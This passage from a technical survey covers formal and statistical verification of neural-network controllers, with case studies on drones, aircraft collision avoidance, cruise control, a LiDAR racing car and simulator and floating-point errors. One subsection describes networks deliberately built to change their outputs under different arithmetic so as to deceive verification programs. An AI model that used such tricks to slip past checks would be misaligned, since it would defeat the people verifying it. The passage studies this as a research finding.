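| Trained for verification | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CAP | 4 | 0% | 63.6% | 59.2% |
| MBPPO | 1 | 41.1% | 75.4% | 73.1% |
| PPO-PID | 3 | 0% | 89.4% | 88.3% |

Of the three controllers without a full proof, CAP has the longest verified horizon, MBPPO has the highest coverage and PPO-PID has the best test results. PPO-PID has no coverage at 15 steps, but in tests it was safe from almost nine in ten start states. In another task, where a drone moves in a vertical plane, CAP had no coverage at 50 steps but was safe in 99.5% of tests over 500 steps.

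The lane-following task shows how much a small region of start states can affect the verified horizon. A controller trained with a method called RESPO had a coverage of 99.8% at 80 steps but a verified horizon of only 7. Someone who saw only the horizon might think the controller was barely verified, but the coverage alone does not show that some start states have no proof beyond the first few steps.

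The controller trained for verification had no failures in tests on any of the five tasks. For the three-dimensional drone, its proof covers only 3% of the 500-step episode, but the test results imply a failure rate below about 3 in 10 million over the full episode, for start states drawn as they were in the tests.

Zero failures over a short horizon is weak evidence of safety at later steps. With fixed obstacles in the vertical plane, MBPPO's controller was safe for 50 steps in 99.9% of tests, but for 500 steps in only 84.5%. A proof covering only the first 50 steps would not have revealed the later failures.

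To prove safety over more steps, Wu and colleagues first train a controller to be verifiably safe for one step, then two, and so on. If some start regions have no proof, they train more controllers for them. The vertical-plane drone with fixed obstacles needed four controllers, and the start state determines which one flies it. In four of the five tasks, the reward was close to or higher than that of the other methods. In lane following, it was 214, compared with 320 to 383 for the other methods.

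Clavière and colleagues used coverage to assess ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once per second, the system issues an instruction to fly straight or to turn left or right, gently or sharply. It uses several neural networks, which learned to imitate a large table of instructions through supervised learning. Reachability analysis works the same way for these networks as for those trained by reinforcement learning.

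In the analysis, another aircraft comes within 8,000 feet at the same altitude and continues in a straight line. Both aircraft have fixed speeds, and a collision means that they come within 500 feet of each other. The researchers divided the other aircraft's possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 cells. If they couldn't prove a cell safe, they split it into eight smaller ones, up to twice. With $n_d$ the number of cells proved safe after $d$ splits, the coverage is

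$$c = \frac{100\%}{198{,}764} \sum_{d=0}^{2} \frac{n_d}{8^d}.$$

The analysis took about 12 days and reached 90.3% coverage. For the other 9.7%, there is neither a proof nor a known collision. Coverage was about 75% when the other aircraft approached from the left or right and between 85% and 100% elsewhere. Like the safe rate of Corsi and colleagues, coverage gives every cell equal weight, so 90.3% is not the probability that a real encounter is safe.

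Some cells may be undecided because of how the program saves time. It keeps at most five boxes per cell and merges the closest ones when there are more. Merging stops the number of boxes from growing exponentially, but each merged box also contains states the aircraft may never reach. König and colleagues never merge boxes, which avoids false alarms from these extra states but uses up the memory.

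The analysis also covers every moment between decisions, whereas the CartPole analysis checks the state only once per step. Fast aircraft could pass too close to each other between two checks. The proof does not cover every cell, so Clavière and colleagues suggest switching to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a cell without a proof.

### Mapping every unsafe decision

A proof can also cover an unlimited number of steps. Let $I$ be a set of safe states, and let $A(s)$ be a set of actions that are known to keep the system in $I$. If the controller's action is always in this set,

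$$\forall s \in I: \ \pi(s) \in A(s),$$

then a system that starts in $I$ stays there forever. The verifier only has to check single decisions, so errors don't build up from step to step.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use this approach for adaptive cruise control. As in Fulton and Platzer's experiment, a theorem prover first establishes which accelerations are safe. Fulton and Platzer used a shield to restrict the controller to those accelerations, while Teuber and colleagues check in advance whether a trained network stays within them without a shield.

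Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the boundary of the safe set is curved. Fast programs for analysing neural networks can only handle straight boundaries. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate the curve with straight lines, which creates false alarms, and then check each suspicious region exactly. The exact check is manageable because the kind of network they use is linear within each region. Their method is sound and complete.

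The analysis of one network took 87 seconds and showed that 1,889 suspicious regions were false alarms. For about 3% of possible inputs, the network produced an acceleration that broke the rules. Breaking the rules doesn't always cause a crash, but a simulation that passed through a region of such inputs ended in a crash.

The researchers then retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the episodes in the unsafe regions. They proved the resulting network safe for unlimited time, except when the cars were almost touching and had nearly the same speed. They suggest using emergency braking for those states.

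They also tried four other verification programs on 0.009% of the states their own method had verified. Three gave no answer, and the fourth proved safety for only 0.1 seconds. Their own method had already proved these states safe, so the lack of a proof reflected the limits of the other programs.

In a different test, Teuber and colleagues trained a controller to steer an airship around obstacles in random wind. The airship flew for 30,000 steps without a crash, but the analysis found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions were dangerous only when combined with certain sequences of gusts, which hardly ever occurred in the simulator.

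The simulated test and the proof attempt assess different risks. If each gust is random and independent, the chance that ten in a row are among the strongest 10% in one direction is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. Real wind often blows in the same direction for a while, so such a sequence could be far more common outdoors. A proof for every possible sequence of gusts would cover both kinds of wind. But if real wind were as random as the simulator's, the controller might almost never crash, even though it failed verification.

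### Statistical guarantees

Some papers describe a controller as "verified" on the basis of sampled episodes. Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, do this for a wheeled robot that has to avoid a moving obstacle by turning in a prescribed direction. They run the robot from $N$ random start states. If it follows the rule every time, then

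$$P(\text{a new episode follows the rule}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{with confidence } 1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^N.$$

With 50 episodes and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the confidence is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92.3%. This describes how reliable the test is at showing that the robot follows the rule in at least 95% of episodes. A robot below that threshold would have at most a 7.7% chance of passing.

This is the same calculation as for any test without failures, and the robot could still break the rule in up to one episode in twenty. The guarantee holds only if the start states during use have the same distribution as those in the test.

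But a statistical guarantee is much easier to obtain than a proof. The researchers don't need to know the equations of the environment or what is inside the controller, and they can test complicated rules that would be hard to express as a set of unsafe states.

Their experiment also shows why a statistical guarantee may not carry over to a changed controller. They first tested a hand-designed controller while adding small random changes, within set limits, to its actions. They then used reinforcement learning to choose changes within the same limits that would help the robot reach its goal faster. A proof covering every change within those limits would have applied to the learned controller too. The test had covered only random changes, and the learned controller mostly chose changes close to the limits, so the researchers tested it again. It followed the rule in all 50 episodes.

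## Why can a verified controller still fail?

A safety proof shows that a system stays safe if the environment, the sensors and the computer behave as the model assumes. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) separates an abstract guarantee, which holds for a model, from an operational guarantee, which holds for the physical system. The paper defines an assumption as a condition under which the abstract guarantee carries over to the physical system.

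If $A_1, \dots, A_k$ are the assumptions and $\varphi$ is the safety property, a correct proof establishes that

$$(A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_k) \Rightarrow \varphi, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \neg\varphi \Rightarrow (\neg A_1 \vee \dots \vee \neg A_k).$$

In words, if the system breaks the property, at least one assumption was false. The formula doesn't identify which one.

### The assumptions behind one proof

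In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to steer a small racing car around a corner between two hallways. The car's only sensor is a LiDAR, which measures distances by sending out laser rays. Each network receives the lengths of 21 rays ten times per second and sets the steering angle, while the throttle stays constant.

For ten of twelve networks, the researchers used reachability analysis to prove that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds. That is long enough to turn the corner and reach about the middle of the next hallway. The analysis ran out of time for the other two networks.

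| Part of the proof | In the racing car's proof | A crash it doesn't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The car moves in the direction it points | The tyres slide on a wet floor |
| Sensing | Every ray gives the distance to a wall | A ray fails to register a wall |
| Start states | A strip 20 cm wide in the middle of the hallway | Someone puts the car down beside a wall |
| Horizon | 7 seconds, or 70 decisions | The car hits a wall after 8 seconds |
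| Property | The car keeps its distance from the walls | The car hits another car |
| Arithmetic | The network computes with exact real numbers | Rounding changes a steering command near a wall |

The proof would still be correct after any of these crashes. Two of the failures in the table have already happened in simulation. The vehicle of Stolz and colleagues crashed when its brakes were weaker than the ones assumed in its shield, and some CartPole controllers let the pole fall after the last step that VESPA had verified.

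### Crashes caused by reflected rays

Ivanov and colleagues then tested all twelve networks on the real car. Each network drove ten seven-second runs in a hallway with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten in the same hallway with the covers removed.

| Networks | Crashes with surfaces covered | Crashes in the unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with a proof | 10 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
| Two without a proof | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
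| All twelve | 11 of 120 | 48 of 120 |

The test counted a run as unsafe only if the car hit a wall. A car that came within 0.3 metres of a wall without touching it would have broken the property, but the run would have counted as safe.

The researchers trace the crashes to the sensing assumption. In their model, if the car is at distance $d$ from a wall and a ray leaves at an angle $\alpha$ from the shortest line to that wall, the reading is $d / \cos\alpha$. But a shiny surface can deflect the ray, and the reading is then the same as if there were no obstacle in that direction. The model was fairly accurate for rays that weren't deflected. With the car standing still, more than 90% of them came within 5 cm of the predicted length. Some faulty readings also occurred in the covered hallway, and the researchers attribute the crashes there to those readings.

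Ivanov and colleagues tested this explanation in the simulator by removing five rays at random near the corner. Four of the verified networks, which had been safe with every ray present, now completed 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of their runs safely. In the unmodified hallway, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. Missing rays are therefore enough to cause crashes like those in the hallway, although other errors may have contributed.

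The paper describes the verification result as strongly correlated with safe behaviour in the covered hallway. Its figures don't show that verification made the networks safer, because the two unverified networks were safe there in 19 of 20 runs. In the unmodified hallway, one verified network crashed in all ten runs, while one of the unverified networks crashed in only two. The proof covers a network's behaviour only when its readings are accurate. The training algorithm seems to have mattered more than verification. Verified networks trained with TD3 crashed in 10 of 60 runs in the unmodified hallway, while those trained with DDPG, the older algorithm that TD3 improves on, crashed in 26 of 40.

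### Highway driving and the simulator's own assumptions

A failure count from a simulator also depends on a model. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, compared the two kinds of evidence for a car that follows another in a single lane. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They used it to prove that the following car can avoid a collision for unlimited time if it starts with enough room to stop:

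$$x_e + \frac{v_e^2}{2B} + L \;<\; x_o + \frac{v_o^2}{2B'}.$$

Here $x_e$ and $v_e$ are the position and speed of the following car, $x_o$ and $v_o$ are those of the front car, and $L$ is the length of a car. $B$ is the braking always available to the following car, and $B'$ is the hardest possible braking of the front car. As in Fulton and Platzer's cruise-control experiment, the controller may coast or accelerate only if the following car will still have room to brake afterwards.

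Suppose the following car travels at 30 metres per second and the front car at 20, both can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and $L$ is 5 metres. The cars need 90 and 40 metres to stop, so the distance between their positions must be more than 90 − 40 + 5 = 55 metres. If another car cuts in 30 metres ahead, the new situation is not among the start states the proof covers, and no controller could guarantee safety if that car brakes hard.

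The researchers wanted to check neural networks against this rule, but the simulator did not follow its written specification. In the specification, "brake" slows the car. In the simulator's default setting, it lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would speed up to 15 when told to brake. The researchers changed the setting and trained a new network.

This first network drove flawlessly in the simulator's ordinary traffic. When the front car made an emergency stop and the following car had only its minimum braking power, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. Verification found nearly 15,000 input regions in which the network broke the rule. The researchers ran simulations from a sample input in each region and found 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. They found 3,593 crashes when the front car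 braked hard.

The front car rarely brakes hard in ordinary traffic, so the network had little chance to learn from hard braking. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a second network among cars that had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision. This second network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking front car. Verification still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with a braking front car.

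The second network could have a clean record over 1,000 runs and still crash thousands of times, because those runs only sampled the start states, whereas verification searched the whole range. Its larger crash counts don't show that it was worse than the first network. They come from start states chosen because the network broke the rule there, and the second analysis also included traffic with up to five cars instead of two.

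Some of the crashes contradicted the proof. In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking front car, the following car crashed even if it braked immediately, which should have been safe. Prebet and colleagues call these "Euler crashes", after the Euler method that the simulator uses to approximate continuous motion in small time steps. In its simplest form, with step length $h$ and braking $b$, the method computes

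$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h\,v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k - h\,b.$$

The car covers each step at the speed it had when the step began, although it is slowing down throughout. Adding up the steps gives a stopping distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{vh}{2},$$

where only the first term is physically correct. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5, the true distance is 40 metres. The simulated distance is 41 metres with ten steps per second and 40.1 metres with a hundred. If a stationary car is 40.5 metres ahead, the coarse simulation ends in a crash and the fine one doesn't.

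With finer steps, the crashes under braking disappeared. But the network's own driving still led to a crash in almost all of these cases, so the coarse steps did not cause its failures.

Errors of this kind can also hide failures. If a simulator updates the speed before the position, the same formula has a minus sign, and the simulated car stops after 39 metres. A real car would hit an obstacle 39.5 metres away that the simulated car avoids. A count of zero failures also depends on the simulator's time step.

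Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct and the simulator as wrong because the written specification supported the model. They acknowledge that this won't always be the right choice. When a proof and a simulation disagree, researchers need measurements of the physical system to find out which describes it better.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verification programs analyse a neural network as a function of real numbers. A deployed network usually runs in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. The order of operations can then change the result. In the common 64-bit format,

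$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1,$$

because the format cannot represent $2^{53}+1$ and rounds it to $2^{53}$. The order of additions in a network can vary with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs it handles at once.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid sums like these in networks that recognise handwritten digits to show how far a deployed network can differ from the verified one. Each network changed its answers if its sum differed from the result its designer expected a verifier to find. One network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics card, was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate in batches of ten.

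All eight verification programs tested missed the behaviour that depended on precision and the hardest version of the behaviour that depended on the order of additions. The programs correctly bound the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network's output can fall outside those bounds.

Szász and colleagues built these networks to deceive verifiers, so their results don't show how often rounding causes ordinary controllers to fail. The results are more worrying if the network comes from someone the user doesn't trust. For an ordinary controller, rounding matters most near a boundary between two actions, where a tiny error can change the chosen action from "brake" to "coast".

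A proof can allow for such errors in advance. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, illustrate the problem with a robot at distance $p$ from a wall. It can only move forward or stand still, and it chooses a speed $v$ once every $T$ seconds such that

$$p - Tv \ge 0.$$

With exact arithmetic, this rule is safe, but it lets the robot drive right up to the wall, where the only permitted speed is zero. If a rounding error or an imprecise motor moves the robot forward even slightly from there, it hits the wall. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because repeated errors can still push the robot forward. A robot that can reverse can avoid this by choosing a speed that satisfies $p - T(v + \delta) \ge 0$, where $\delta$ is the largest possible error in its speed. At the wall, it would then back away at a speed of at least $\delta$.

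The cruise-control rules in Teuber and colleagues' 2024 proof had a similar weakness, because they relied on the car braking with exactly its full force. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert changed the rules and proved a network safe for errors of up to 1.0 in its acceleration command. The proof took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for exact arithmetic. They then generated a fixed-point version of the network, which has a known limit on rounding error, and kept its total error within 1.0. The proof therefore covers the program that runs on the chip, as long as all the errors together stay within that bound.

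### Finding the assumption that broke

When a verified controller fails, engineers should check which assumption was false before they retrain it. A log of the run can show whether the start state was inside the verified range and whether the failure came after the verified horizon. They can feed the recorded sensor readings to a reference version of the network to see whether it gives the same actions. For the dynamics, they can compare each measured state with the model's prediction:

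$$\big\|\, s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t) \,\big\| \le \varepsilon.$$

A difference above the tolerance $\varepsilon$ means that the model or the measurement was wrong. If every assumption held and the system still broke the property, the proof must be wrong. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding errors in two verification programs led them to accept false claims.

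A runtime monitor makes this comparison while the system runs, so that the system can switch to a backup controller or ask for help before a failure. Control engineers call the underlying problem model-plant mismatch, as *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies runtime monitoring to Autoware, a software package for self-driving vehicles. Its proof concerns an abstract model, and a monitor checks whether the real program's behaviour fits that model within set tolerances.

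The tolerance can be hard to choose, because ordinary noise sets off alarms if it is too small and the monitor misses real deviations if it is too large. Prebet and colleagues had this problem when they added a shield to their first network. Like Fulton and Platzer's shield, it was meant to switch off whenever the simulator differed from the model, but that would have left it off in most situations. They changed the monitor to check only whether the current state was in the safe set. With the shield on, the crash rate with a braking front car fell from 99.6% to zero, but the monitor no longer tested whether the front car behaved as the proof assumed.

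Some verification assumptions can't be observed directly, so a monitor has to estimate the probability that they hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) uses two monitors for each of two simulated systems. One estimates whether the state and sensor noise are within the verified range, and the other estimates whether the recent motion matches the model. Multiplying their outputs gives a combined confidence, so estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.45.

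For an underpowered car that had to climb a hill, the combined monitor gave a randomly chosen safe moment a higher confidence than an unsafe one about 78% of the time. The separate monitors did so 70% and 67% of the time. For an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, the figures were 82% for the combined monitor and 80% and 66% for the separate ones. Even the combined monitor would still miss some failures or raise many false alarms.

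### Tests under deliberate disturbance

Researchers can also break a proof's assumptions on purpose and measure what happens, as in the simulation with missing LiDAR rays and the cruise-control experiment with injected errors. Ruchkin and colleagues made the hill steeper in some runs of a hill-climbing car, and gave an underwater vehicle a 33% chance of a stuck fin, which limited how sharply it could turn. When the assumptions were false, the car succeeded in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6%, so a broken assumption was a strong sign of failure in these two systems. If the assumptions had been more cautious, more of the runs that broke them might have been safe.

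Such tests are most useful if the disturbance increases in stages, because the results then show how much error the controller can tolerate. Suppose a shield always leaves a car 44 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Full braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 40 metres, so the car can still stop in time if its brakes lose up to 9% of their force. A test could reduce the braking force by 5%, 10% and 20% and report the failure rate each time. A crash at 5% would mean that something other than the brakes had also gone wrong.

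Another approach is to measure the range of conditions a controller can handle. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, gradually enlarge the region in which a controller passes statistical tests in simulation. They report that the size of this region indicates the controller's quality before deployment on a real robot. The guarantee is statistical and comes from the simulator.

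Verified networks crashed the racing car in 36 of 100 runs, but the proof still helps to narrow the search for the cause. If a verified network crashes within 7 seconds of starting inside the strip, and the proof is correct, then the readings, the car's motion or the arithmetic must have differed from the model. Covering the reflective surfaces, which changed only the readings, reduced the crashes from 36 to 10. A crash by either of the two networks without a proof could also happen because the network steers into the wall even when every reading is correct.
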